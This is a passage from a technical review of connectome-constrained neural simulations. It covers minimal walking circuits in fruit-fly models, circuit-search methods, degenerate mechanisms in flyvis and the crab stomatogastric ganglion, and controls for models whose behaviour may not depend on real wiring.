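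The three neurons are not equally necessary. Silencing E1 or E2 in the full network abolished the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took its place. In 102 pruning runs, the final circuit contained E1, E2 and a different inhibitory neuron, I2. Another 123 runs ended with five neurons. In a second connectome, from a female fly, pruning most often left a four-neuron circuit that included E1, E2 and I2.

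The circuit also depended on the input. When Pugliese and colleagues stimulated a different type of descending neuron, DNb08, the most common circuit had five neurons, including E1 and E2. But 129 runs produced a circuit without E1, even though silencing E1 in the full network abolished the DNb08 rhythm. Deleting other neurons may have made E1 dispensable, or the random properties in those runs may have made it unimportant from the start.

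These results concern the model, and the circuit in the animal is less certain. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) describes a study by Salil Bidaye's group, which traced connections from the descending neurons for walking forwards, walking backwards and stopping. These converge on five neurons in the nerve cord, only one of which belongs to the model's three-neuron circuit. Bidaye's circuit also includes a possible route for coordinating the left and right legs, which the simulation failed to coordinate. Neither group knows exactly why the results differ. The tracing considered only direct connections from descending neurons, so it may have missed some of the circuit's neurons.

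### Re-testing the walking circuit

In November 2026, Mahdavi and colleagues tested the three-neuron circuit again in the released simulator. They protected the stimulated DNg100 cell and the 144 motor neurons from removal, because a search could otherwise appear to succeed by deleting neurons that define the task. With E1, E2 and I1, these 145 neurons make a circuit of 148.

They required the rhythm score to fall by no more than 0.05 on average, compared with the full network, and to stay above the original threshold of 0.5 in at least 80% of cases. They tested each candidate on 32 random draws of the neurons' properties that they had not used in any search.

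| Kept in addition to the 145 protected neurons | Average fall in score | Draws with a rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Any one or two of E1, E2 and I1 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| E1, E2 and I1 | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| E1, E2 and I2 | 0.078 | 31 of 32 |
| E1, E2, I1 and I2 | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |
| E1, E2, I1 and 73 random neurons | 0.009–0.024 | 32 of 32 |
| 76 random neurons, without E1, E2 or I1 | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |

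The 148-neuron circuit was therefore sufficient, and each of its three interneurons was necessary within it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the full network can do without I1, because the full network has other inhibitory neurons that can replace I1 and the 148-neuron circuit does not.

Replacing any of the three neurons with the neuron of the same cell type on the other side of the body also destroyed the rhythm. This is unsurprising, because each of these cell types has one neuron per leg, so the replacement belongs to a different leg's circuit.

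Removing any one or two of the three interneurons gives six smaller subsets, of 146 or 147 neurons, and none of them passed. There are about 14.8 billion ways to choose three neurons from the 4,459 that the search could remove, and Mahdavi and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out the others. A different set of three might also work, and so might some set of one or two.

In the worst of the 32 draws, the score fell by 0.332, so the circuit would have failed if the limit of 0.05 had applied to every draw rather than to the average. Adding I2 reduced the worst fall to 0.004. Although 32 successes out of 32 rule out a failure rate above about 9%, the true rate could still be a few per cent.

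Mahdavi and colleagues' measurements also show both signs of the interaction. In the circuit that contains E1, E2, I1 and I2, the interaction between the two inhibitory neurons is:

0.0004 + 0.912 − 0.078 − 0.017 ≈ +0.82

Removing I1 alone causes damage of 0.078, and removing I2 alone causes damage of 0.017. Each neuron can largely compensate for the loss of the other, so ranking neurons by their single effects would put both far below E1 and E2. In the 148-neuron circuit, the interaction between E1 and E2 is 0.017 + 0.912 − 0.912 − 0.912 ≈ −0.89, because each is necessary.

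Mahdavi and colleagues report one such dominant pair, E1 and E2, and values between −0.06 and −0.10 for the other pairs. But they also found that removing any one or two of E1, E2 and I1 did the same damage, which implies that I1 also has a value of −0.89 with E1 and with E2. The weak values may belong to pairs that include I2. Mahdavi and colleagues caution that an earlier version of their calculation had a sign error and that others should reproduce the sizes of these values before relying on them.

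The re-test is limited as independent evidence for the three-neuron circuit because it uses the same simulator and rhythm score that produced it. As Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge, agreement shows only that the result is consistent. The re-test is useful for stating exactly what the circuit is sufficient for.

### Other tolerances and other tasks

When I2 replaces I1, the circuit's score falls by 0.078, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.05 but passes at 0.10. A 149-neuron circuit with a different set of four interneurons also passes at 0.10, so doubling the permitted loss raises the number of correct answers from one to at least three. Pugliese and colleagues' pruning had already found the I2 version, because their method required a score of only 0.5.

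*Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator* similarly reports two forms of minimal circuit across models of the worm's nerve cord that could all produce its movement. The models used a statistical summary of the wiring, so the study then checked the actual connectomes and found all the key components of one form together at three places in the hermaphrodite. Anatomy can sometimes narrow the choice of circuit in this way, but it doesn't settle the choice between I1 and I2, because both exist in the fly's nerve cord and have strong connections to E1 and E2.

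Mahdavi and colleagues also kept the tolerance at 0.05 and changed the task. The original task requires the active motor neurons to have an average rhythm score of at least 0.5. The new one requires at least half as many motor neurons to oscillate as in the full network, which in practice means about one. The best circuit their search found for the original task had 10 interneurons besides the protected 145, and the best for the new task had 4. Three of these interneurons, including E1 and E2, were in both circuits.

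The difference between the two sets of interneurons is weaker evidence than it appears that the tasks need different neurons. The search returned 10 interneurons for the original task, although E1, E2 and I1 alone had passed that task at the same tolerance. Some of the difference must therefore come from the search, which stopped before reaching the smallest known circuit. A weaker version of the search found the same 4 interneurons for the new task, so at least that result is reproducible. But nobody has reported whether E1, E2 and I1 would pass the new task.

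### When the search fails

Testing every possible set is out of the question in a network of this size, so the circuit a researcher reports depends on the search method. Mahdavi and colleagues compared three:

- **One at a time:** try removing single neurons, and keep the removal that does least damage.
- **Bundles:** try removing groups of various sizes, and swap neurons in and out.
- **Splitting:** try removing a large group. If that fails, divide the group and test each part.

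Splitting is fast when only a few neurons among many are necessary. With 1,024 neurons, one of them necessary, repeated halving takes 1 + 2 × 10 = 21 tests, compared with 1,024 for testing each neuron once. But if interchangeable neurons A and B are in different groups, the behaviour survives removing either group alone but not both, so the method has to go back and apply the removals one by one. In small artificial systems, this happened in about 73% of the relevant checks when the system contained an interchangeable pair, and never when the effects simply added up.

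On the walking model, splitting reached 148 neurons in five of seven attempts, after 66 to 97 simulations. Three of the five found E1, E2 and I1, and the other two found the version with I2. The remaining two attempts got stuck at 319 and 4,046 neurons. The bundle search stopped at 221 neurons after 400 simulations, and 73 of those were irrelevant.

None of the three methods was best everywhere. In artificial systems of 10 neurons, where Mahdavi and colleagues could check every subset, removing neurons one at a time found the smallest set in all 21 tests, while the bundle search missed it in 11. In a simulation of the complete male nervous system, with 176,422 neurons, removing neurons one at a time was far too slow. Splitting used fewer simulations than the bundle search there but did worse, and the only circuit it found at the strictest tolerance was the intact network. Mahdavi and colleagues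 did not run Pugliese and colleagues' pruning method under the same limits, so that method may be better than all three.

The bundle search did no better than chance in another simulation, which had 2,488 nerve-cord neurons. Removing the 276 neurons it selected reduced the match to the normal motor response by 0.490, and removing 276 random ones reduced it by 0.502. That model had no inhibition, which probably made its neurons have more similar effects. When Mahdavi and colleagues added inhibitory neurons, the search removed all 2,416 unprotected neurons and still passed. The 72 protected neurons reproduced 95% of the response by themselves, which left no circuit to find among the others.

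The simulation of the complete nervous system gave the opposite result. Its 18,752 protected sensory and motor neurons failed every test when all other neurons were removed. Adding 93 neurons chosen by the bundle search was enough to pass, while adding 788 random ones did worse on average. But the tolerance was loose, at 0.5, and the response still fell by 0.46, so the small circuit explains only part of the behaviour.

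### Cell types and connections in flyvis

All of these searches removed whole neurons, but even a minimal set of neurons can contain unnecessary connections. Pugliese and colleagues found that three of the six connections among E1, E2 and I1 are enough to produce a rhythm. These three form a loop from E1 to E2, E2 to I1, and I1 back to E1. Dhawan's flyvis experiments show how much the choice of unit can matter in a larger circuit.

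Dhawan could not simply measure the model's final estimate of motion, because the decoder reads 34 cell types and silencing most of them interferes with the decoder itself. The target was instead the directional tuning of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes. For a cell that responds with strength *P* to its preferred direction and *N* to the opposite one, selectivity is:

selectivity = (*P* − *N*) / (|*P*| + |*N*|)

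A subtype passed if it kept at least half the selectivity it has in the full model and its preferred direction moved by no more than 45 degrees. A circuit passed if at least six of the eight subtypes did. Because subtypes are compared with the full model, a circuit can pass even if that version of flyvis has wrongly tuned T4 cells.

Dhawan started with the photoreceptors, the next layer of cells, and T4 and T5, then repeatedly added whichever cell type improved the result most. This produced a passing circuit in six of ten models, after 4 to 9 additions. Adding a cell type also added all its outgoing connection classes, so Dhawan then removed the added classes one by one as long as the circuit still passed.

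| Model | Cell types added | Connection classes they bring | Classes left after pruning | Subtypes passing when response size also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 4 | 101 | 13 | 5 of 8 |
| 003 | 4 | 71 | 14 | 6 of 8 |
| 004 | 9 | 153 | 26 | 5 of 8 |
| 005 | 6 | 120 | 18 | 7 of 8 |
| 007 | 9 | 117 | 31 | 4 of 8 |
| 009 | 9 | 164 | 15 | 1 of 8 |

A circuit with 4 added cell types is not necessarily smaller than one with 13 added connection classes, because one cell type can carry dozens of connection classes. Every circuit also includes 184 classes from the starting set. In the cell-type circuits, 74% to 91% of the added classes were unnecessary. A claim that a circuit needs a certain cell type may therefore be correct even though the circuit doesn't need most of that type's connections.

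The pruned circuits are not unique either. In 455 of the 615 pruning steps, the choice of which connection to remove was too close to be numerically reliable, so another run could end with different connections.

Adding connection classes one at a time, up to a limit of 60, failed in all ten models, as it had when the target was the decoder's output. The successful cell-type circuits had added at least 71 classes, so the limit may have been too low. The score also counts only whole subtypes, so many single additions leave it unchanged.

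The last column of the table shows a problem with using selectivity as the criterion, which is that a ratio doesn't measure the size of the response. A cell with responses of 10 and 2 has a selectivity of 8/12, or 0.67, and so does a cell with responses of 0.1 and 0.02. The second cell's signal is a hundred times weaker, and the cells downstream might not detect it. When Dhawan also required the difference between the two responses to stay between half and twice its normal size, only two of the six cell-type circuits (those of models 003 and 005) still passed. Dhawan did not repeat this check on the pruned connections.

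### What a benchmark has to specify

The question "Which neurons generate the walking rhythm?" has no single answer, even in a fully known simulation. A benchmark can make the question definite by specifying four things.

The task has to include every property of the behaviour that the circuit should preserve. E1, E2 and I1 are a correct answer if the task is only to produce a rhythm, but not if the rhythm must also speed up with a stronger input. In flyvis, requiring the right response size as well as the right direction eliminated four of six circuits.

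A benchmark needs an explicit limit on loss, and a rule for whether that limit applies to the average or to every case. With a limit of 0.05, the 148-neuron circuit passes on average but fails in its worst case.

The benchmark has to specify whether to remove neurons, cell types or connections, because each choice gives a different circuit and the circuits' sizes cannot be compared. It also has to specify what replaces a removed signal, since that choice changed which connections mattered in flyvis.

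The search for the smallest circuit protects certain input and output neurons from removal. Stimulating DNb08 instead of DNg100 changes the circuit. The protected neurons also need to be tested alone. If they already pass, as they did in one of the nerve-cord simulations, any set of additional neurons will look sufficient.

With these fixed, anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it, and a benchmark should accept every circuit that passes. At a tolerance of 0.10, both the walking circuit with I1 and the one with I2 pass. Scoring circuits by size is harder, because in a network of thousands of neurons nobody can rule out a smaller one. A benchmark can still reward a method for finding a smaller circuit than any known, but researchers can be sure they have the smallest only in networks where they have tested every subset, or where they planted the circuit and confirmed that nothing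 smaller works.

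## Models with the same wiring that work differently

In Pugliese and colleagues' simulations of walking, pruning runs that used the same wiring but different random values for the neurons' unmeasured properties did not always end with the same circuit. In flyvis, the unmeasured values come from training on a task instead, but wiring and task together still often allow several mechanisms. Trained models can therefore work differently from one another, and the textbook account of the fly can't be assumed to be correct for all of them.

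### Two synapses in a row

Suppose an input neuron excites a middle neuron, which excites an output neuron. With strengths *w*₁ and *w*₂ and an input of *x*:

middle = *w*₁ × *x*,  output = *w*₂ × middle = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × *x*

The output depends only on the product of the two strengths, so strengths of 2 and 3 give the same behaviour as strengths of 6 and 1. For an input of 1:

| Strengths | Middle neuron | Output | Output without the first synapse | Output after adding 1 to the middle neuron |
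|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 and 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

Neither training on the output nor ablation can distinguish these networks, but recording the middle neuron can. If its activity is 2, the first strength must be 2 and the second must be 6/2 = 3. Adding a fixed amount to the middle neuron's activity also distinguishes them.

flyvis has the same freedom. A modeller could double a cell type's resting potential and the strength of every connection into it, then halve the strength of every connection out of it, and all the other cell types would behave as before. (Photoreceptors are an exception, because the stimulus reaches them at a fixed strength, and the decoder would have to halve its own weights for any type it reads.) This does little harm to a benchmark based on removing connections, because the effects of removal are the same in both versions.

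Parallel routes are a more serious problem. Suppose the input reaches the output through two neurons, A and B, whose contributions add up. In one network, A contributes 5 and B contributes 1. In a second, A contributes 1 and B contributes 5. Both networks output 6, but removing A lowers the output by 5 in the first and by only 1 in the second. The wiring diagram and the behaviour are identical, but the correct ranking of the two neurons is reversed.

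### Recovering a teacher's activity

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of how much of a network's activity remains undetermined when its connectome is known. They simulated pairs of networks, in which a "teacher" stands for the animal and a "student" has the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as gain (how strongly a neuron responds to its input) and bias (a constant input, similar to the resting potential in flyvis). They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then compared the activity of the remaining neurons in the two networks. Two of the teachers had wiring from fly connectomes, one from a movement circuit in the larva and the other from the adult's heading circuit.

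In a talk on the theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reported that networks with the same connectome can perform the same task with different internal activity, so matching the task often doesn't determine that activity. Recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove this ambiguity. Given such recordings, the student network predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance, but it failed without the connectome.

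The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the teacher's activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns needed to describe it), not on the number of neurons. Suppose every neuron's activity is a mixture of two patterns, *p* and *q*. If one recorded neuron carries *p* + *q* and another carries *p* − *q*, half their sum is *p* and half their difference is *q*. Another thousand neurons that mix the same two patterns would not add a third. Training the student still requires finding each neuron's mixture, and the wiring probably helps with that.

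The theory also estimates which neurons would improve predictions most if recorded. In the chain, every candidate network produces the same output, so recording the output neuron again would add nothing, but one recording of the middle neuron would determine both strengths. This bears on the first reviewer's question in the flyvis *Peer Review File* about which extra measurements would best separate conflicting models.

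For a benchmark, these results have two limitations. First, the student and teacher follow the same equations, whereas a real T4 cell may divide its inputs in a way that flyvis cannot. Second, predicting activity is easier than recovering a mechanism. Allier and colleagues' noise-free network forecast flyvis's ordinary activity best, even though its estimates of flyvis's parameters were the worst.

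### How far sparse wiring helps

Lappalainen and colleagues are more optimistic about using wiring and task alone. Their handwritten-digit experiment suggested that training is more likely to find the right mechanism when the wiring is sparse.

However, sparse wiring doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Each neuron in the two-synapse chain has at most one input, but the connection strengths are still undetermined. Correlation also doesn't detect this difference in strengths. For inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the middle neuron's activity is 2, 4 and 6 in one version and 6, 12 and 18 in the other, a correlation of 1. Correlation is therefore acceptable for predicting which stimuli a neuron prefers, but not for estimating its connection strengths. Even by this lenient measure, the sparse networks' median correlation of 0.85 leaves about 28% of the variation in a neuron's responses unexplained (1 − 0.85²).

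flyvis also has few free parameters because cells of the same type share them, but this helps only if the sharing resembles the animal's. When Lappalainen and colleagues merged the four T4 subtypes into one type, and did the same for T5, the predictions were just as good. When they merged 37 excitatory types into one and 22 inhibitory types into another, the predictions became about as poor as those of models with random parameters.

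The two groups disagree less than it may seem. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also found that a connectome greatly narrows the possibilities, and Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models because they expected that wiring and task might not determine the parameters.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Neuroscientists knew about this problem long before connectome-constrained models. Degeneracy, in which different parameters or mechanisms produce the same behaviour, is especially well documented in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls the stomach in crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker group fires a burst first, followed by a neuron called LP and then the PY neurons.

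Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version with one model neuron of each kind and seven inhibitory synapses. They chose from five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Four synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, ranging from zero to strong enough to fix the receiving cell's voltage. They ran every combination:

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

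About 20% of the circuits fired in the correct order. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts, in recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%, all 15 features fell within the lobsters' range. These circuits included every combination of model neurons. Two of them produced almost indistinguishable rhythms even though the properties that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold.

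Prinz and colleagues also applied a stricter criterion. They picked a realistic circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found 633 circuits whose 15 features were all within 10% of that circuit's values. Across this group, most synapses still varied over the full range of strengths, including zero. Removing a synapse of zero strength has no effect, so an interpretability method could correctly classify the same synapse as irrelevant in one circuit and important in another with nearly the same rhythm.

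Conversely, circuits with identical synaptic strengths produced very different rhythms, or none, when their neurons had different properties. So even a connectome that included the strength of every synapse would not be enough to predict what this circuit does.

The behaviour did constrain some parameters. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than the second-weakest non-zero setting in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. The speed of the rhythm depended largely on the circuit's pacemaker. Questions about these features have similar answers in every realistic circuit, so a benchmark could use them without specifying which circuit a method has analysed.

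Real animals may not vary this much, since Prinz and colleagues deliberately chose a wide range of strengths. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the claim that real circuits vary so widely. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that experiments have found two- to sixfold variation in many of the parameters that matter in this ganglion. That is far less than the simulated range, but enough for two animals to produce the same rhythm with different parameter values.

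Disturbing the circuit can reveal such differences. Marder describes experiments in which crabs kept a normal rhythm through large changes in temperature, acidity and other conditions. More extreme changes made the rhythm break down in ways that exposed differences between individuals. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) similarly notes that single neurons with different parameters can behave alike in isolation but respond very differently to the same disturbance.

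*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* started from 100 models with different parameters and similar rhythms. Changing the synapses disrupted those rhythms less than changing the neurons' own properties. This is a problem for modellers who work from connectomes, because electron microscopy gives a rough indication of synaptic strength but very little information about how excitable each neuron is.

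### Opposite directions from the same connections

Training flyvis produces a similar variety. Lappalainen and colleagues grouped the 50 models by how their T4c cells, which prefer upward motion in the fly, responded to film clips:

| T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 |

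The upward and downward groups differ in which of T4c's inhibitory inputs responds to light. In the upward group, as in the fly, Mi4 responds to light, and it sits at the top of the receptive field. In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9 have swapped preferences, so light triggers inhibition from Mi9. An edge moving upward reaches Mi9 first, so T4c responds best to edges moving downward.

The average errors of these two groups differ by less than 0.4%. The task probably penalises the swap so lightly because the decoder learns which direction each cell signals. A T4c cell that prefers downward motion is just as useful to the decoder, as long as another cell signals upward motion.

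One well-chosen measurement can distinguish between models that have the same wiring but work differently, as Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory suggests. Lappalainen and colleagues showed that selecting the models with the correct T4c preference also selects those with the correct preferences in Mi4 and Mi9.

### Choosing models by task error

Without recordings, a modeller might choose the models that perform the task best. This would have helped in the original ensemble, because the upward group had the lowest average error and models with lower error generally had more realistic direction selectivity.

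Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii tested whether this result is reproducible in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (April 2026). They trained new ensembles under nominally identical conditions and compared them with recordings from the fly's motion pathway. The models performed the task similarly well, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably have fly-like tuning. Small changes in the performance measure could also change how the groups ranked. Karaneen and colleagues concluded that task error is not enough to identify the mechanism.

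This is consistent with the correlation in the original ensemble, because better models can tend to be more realistic even if the top-ranked group is the wrong choice, especially when the leading groups are so close. Dhawan found a weaker tendency in the same 50 models. Among the ten with the best task scores in the released files, 51 of 80 T4 and T5 subtypes (64%) had roughly the fly's preferred direction, compared with 139 of 320 (43%) among the other 40 models. Dhawan could not establish how the developers had calculated the released scores, so this comparison is only descriptive.

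### Fifty models under the same tests

The ensemble has 400 preferred directions to check, one for each of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes in each model. Dhawan counted a direction as correct if it was within 45 degrees of the fly's. Random directions would be correct a quarter of the time, or in 100 cases. The models had 190 correct directions with moving gratings and also 190 with moving edges.

A mistake in matching the model's angles to the fly's could have lowered these totals. Dhawan checked for this by rotating and mirroring the expected directions, but none of the seven alternatives matched better. The best alternative swapped the two subtypes that prefer forward and backward motion, and it still matched 156 directions with gratings. These counts imply that correct directions outnumbered reversed ones by only 34, out of 200 cases, for the forward and backward subtypes, and by 64 for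 the upward and downward subtypes.

The number of correct subtypes in a single model ranged from none to all eight, and it could depend on the stimulus. One model had all eight correct with gratings but only two with edges, so a claim that a model has fly-like tuning needs to include how the tuning was measured.

Dhawan then ran three tests on all 50 models. In the first, Dhawan silenced T4 and T5 and counted how many of the eight test clips each model could still reproduce. The second kept only the textbook motion pathway, which consists of the photoreceptors, the L1 to L5 cells, the main inputs to T4 and T5, and T4 and T5 themselves. The third was the cell-type search described earlier for ten models, with up to 15 additions allowed. The second and third tests again required at least six of the eight subtypes to keep their tuning from the full model.

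| Result | Models, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Silencing T4 and T5 leaves at most two of eight clips | 40 |
| Silencing T4 and T5 leaves at least six of eight clips | 2 |
| The textbook pathway alone meets the tuning criterion | 4 |
| The search finds a set of cell types that meets the criterion | 25 |

Dhawan predicted that silencing T4 and T5 would leave at most two clips in every model. The two models that kept six clips are the clearest exceptions. Information about direction must reach their decoders through other cell types. So these two models, unlike the fly, don't need T4 and T5, at least for these clips.

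The result for the other 40 is harder to interpret because silencing T4 and T5 also removes eight of the decoder's 34 inputs. A model could lose the behaviour because its decoder relied on those cells, even if other cells carried information about direction.

The low figure for the textbook pathway is more surprising, because the test only required each model to preserve its own tuning, even if that tuning differed from the fly's. Still, when Dhawan replaced the pathway's 11 intermediate types with random ones, 20 times per model, 989 of the 1,000 random sets preserved no tuned subtype. The textbook set outscored all 20 random sets in 35 of the 50 models. The pathway seems to contain much of what produces the tuning but to need support from other cells.

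That support might be only a constant current that keeps the remaining cells near their normal voltage. Replacing the silenced signals with average values would show how often this happens, but Dhawan did this only for connection classes.

The successful searches suggest which cells were missing. All 25 sets included Mi1, and 23 included TmY15, which isn't part of the textbook pathway. Mi4 and Mi9, the two cells central to the usual explanation of T4, were often absent, appearing in 17 and 16 sets. As with the earlier step-by-step searches, failure in the other 25 models doesn't prove that they lack a small sufficient circuit. Neither the search results nor the effects of silencing T4 and T5 were detectably related to task error, so a modeller could not have predicted them from performance.

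Dhawan also silenced each cell type separately in the ten models with the best scores. Mi4 was among the ten most influential types in every model, and Mi1 in nine. But only two to six of each model's top ten belonged to the textbook pathways for bright and dark motion. Some of the others may matter in the fly as well. C2 recurred among them, and the recent experiments on feedback cells found that blocking it made real T4 and T5 cells less selective.

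The models also differ in which details of an image affect them. Dhawan calculated how small changes at each point of the input would alter each model's estimate of direction, then compared these patterns between models. Their average similarity was 0.14, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The smallest disturbance Dhawan designed to reverse one model's estimate reversed another flyvis model's estimate only 15% of the time. In some of the failures, the second model may have needed only a slightly larger disturbance, because 61% of disturbances also reversed the second model's estimate when all had the same, usually larger, size limit.

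### Changing the training task

All 50 models learned to estimate optic flow. In *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling*, Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) trained models with the same fly wiring on a variety of visual tasks. The models learned many of these tasks, but only tasks that involved detecting motion reliably gave accurate predictions of direction selectivity. The same wiring can therefore support many tasks, and a modeller has to know roughly what the circuit is for before training can produce a fly-like mechanism.

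The choice of images mattered much less. Pei and colleagues generated artificial scenes with different statistical properties, and predictions of direction selectivity were accurate across a range of them, although they had expected the more natural scenes to give better predictions. This makes it less likely that flyvis's tuning depends on the particular animated film used to train it.

Real flies aren't given the correct optic flow to learn from, so Nishiura, Toyoda and Watanabe (2025), in *Unsupervised Future-Predictive Learning in the Connectome-Constrained Drosophila Optical Lobe*, trained their network without such labels. It had to predict the image three frames (60 milliseconds) ahead, using feedback from deeper layers to the photoreceptors. Because moving objects change position between frames, information about motion should help the network predict the image.

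In this network, T4 responded to bright edges and T5 to dark ones, as in the fly, but their subtypes did not divide up the directions of motion as the fly's do. T4a and T4b prefer opposite directions in real flies, yet here both responded least to motion at 240 degrees. Nishiura and colleagues suggest that predicting images may not require cells with separate preferred directions. They also started from random parameters and used a different training schedule, so the new task may not explain the whole difference.

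### Scoring a method on one model

Suppose a method attributes T4c's direction selectivity in one version of flyvis to inhibition from Mi9, while the textbook account attributes it to Mi4. If T4c prefers downward motion in that version, the method may well be right, and scoring it against the textbook would penalise a correct answer. A researcher can check by holding Mi9's output constant in that model, measuring how much selectivity T4c loses, and repeating the test with Mi4.

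Models with the same wiring can work differently, so each one needs its own ground truth, which researchers can obtain by intervening on it. Méloux and colleagues found a different problem, in which many explanations fitted a single network.

Lappalainen and colleagues see the variety as useful for biology, since each group of models is a hypothesis that an experiment can test. It is also useful for testing interpretability methods, because a good method should detect the differences. An AI agent that repeated the textbook explanation for every version of flyvis would be wrong about the reversed ones. A benchmark with only one fly-like model couldn't distinguish that agent from one that had worked out the mechanism.

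This works only for questions on which the models disagree. A method that always named Mi4 as one of the ten most influential cell types would be right for all ten of the models Dhawan tested. A method that always answered "yes" when asked whether silencing T4 and T5 leaves at most two clips would be right for 80% of the ensemble. Average scores can hide the same weakness. Integrated gradients had an average AUROC of 0.80 for cell types across the ten models, but a method could get a good average by giving every model the same list if the models share enough important cell types.

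A researcher could test for this by also scoring each explanation against a model other than the one it explains. In the example with two parallel routes, the true effects of removing A and B are 5 and 1 in one network and 1 and 5 in the other. If a method's output depends on the network it analyses, it should match that network's effects better than the other's. A method that always outputs "5 and 1" would match the first network's effects equally well whichever network it analysed. Dhawan measured all 604 connection classes in ten models, which provides the data for this comparison, but the published scores compare each model's estimates only with its own effects.

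The 50 versions may not cover all the mechanisms that the wiring allows, since they share one training procedure and possibly the same starting values. They also share an equation and a hand-corrected wiring diagram, so agreement among them is weaker evidence about the fly than agreement among independent experiments. TmY15 appears in 23 of 25 successful circuits. It could have a real role in motion detection that biologists have overlooked, or it could compensate for something that every version of flyvis leaves out.

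## Behaviour that does not depend on the real wiring

Networks with different wiring can behave alike, so a simulated fly's movement may depend little on the real fly's connectome, even if it looks realistic. Researchers can check by giving the model the wrong wiring and seeing whether it still moves like a real fly.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (March 2026) joined a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly body. The worm network had 82 sensory neurons, 80 interneurons and 140 motor neurons, and its parameters stayed fixed. It received signals from the fly's body, and an artificial network translated the activity of its motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. They trained the artificial network by deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for better results over many attempts, and the fly body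 learned to walk.

A small example shows how a trained decoder can get the same movement from different networks. Suppose a leg has to push forward for two time steps (1) and back for two (−1), and the decoder can read two neurons:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network X, neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Network X, neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Network Y, neuron 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
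| Network Y, neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Required leg movement | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The decoder can produce the same leg movement from either network by adding the two neurons' signals in network X and subtracting neuron 2's signal from neuron 1's in network Y. Engineers call this approach reservoir computing. A fixed network supplies a variety of signals, and training changes only the decoder that reads them.

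Brunton and colleagues argue that the sphinx's behaviour does not depend on the worm's real wiring. All the learning happens in the decoder, so in their view a randomly connected network could replace the worm's. The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* with its public reviews, in which one reviewer pointed out that the team had not tried this. The reviewer suggested shuffling the worm's connections, or replacing the worm network with a random network or another simple dynamical system.

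Another reviewer doubted that the sphinx was as meaningless as Brunton and colleagues said. Worm crawling and fly walking are both rhythmic, so the decoder might be using a real rhythm from the worm's circuit. The result might not extend to a behaviour such as visual navigation, which would need more specific wiring. The reviewer also asked how Brunton and colleagues could have recognised that the model was useless if they had not already known it had the wrong brain.

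The preprint responded to Eon Systems, a company that had announced two weeks earlier that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. Its video showed a simulated fly walking around a virtual world. According to Eon Systems, the walking came from slightly modified existing controllers that had been trained to imitate real flies. The brain model sent these controllers only a few high-level commands, so realistic leg movements are not evidence that the model works like a fly's brain.

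The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Srinivas Turaga, a developer of flyvis, as saying that any random network connected to the fly body in this way might produce walking. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Shiu's earlier model of feeding had passed a test that was not run on the sphinx, in which shuffling the connection weights almost always stopped the model from working.

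The authors and reviewers broadly agree that such a model becomes informative when it makes predictions that animal experiments could disprove. They differ on how much biological detail it needs. Brunton and colleagues call for models built from detailed biological data. The first reviewer replied that nobody knows which details matter and that adding more may not bring more insight. This reviewer wanted controls to show that each piece of biological structure is necessary for the result.

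### Fly connectomes playing video games

After the male fly connectome was released in September 2026, programmers posted videos in which simulations based on it appeared to play video games. Gizmodo (2026) reports that in one project, each frame of the shooter Doom stimulated the simulated fly's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operated the game's controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine cells as a learning signal. Another programmer connected the simulated fly to Super Mario 64, where Mario jumped and repeatedly bumped into walls.

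Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the projects whose code was available and found that most did not demonstrate a full loop from sensation to action. One project played Beat Saber, a game in which players cut blocks in time to music. Its creator said that the system had overtrained on one track and could not play others. The system also made little use of what was on the screen. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects that trained a flexible controller on top of it or adjusted its connection strengths by gradient descent.

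A simple control would be to show the simulated fly the wrong video. If it still hits the blocks, it has learned the timing of the track and isn't responding to the game. A second control would be to scramble the fly's wiring and repeat the training, but the result depends on the scrambling method.

### Scrambling a network of four neurons

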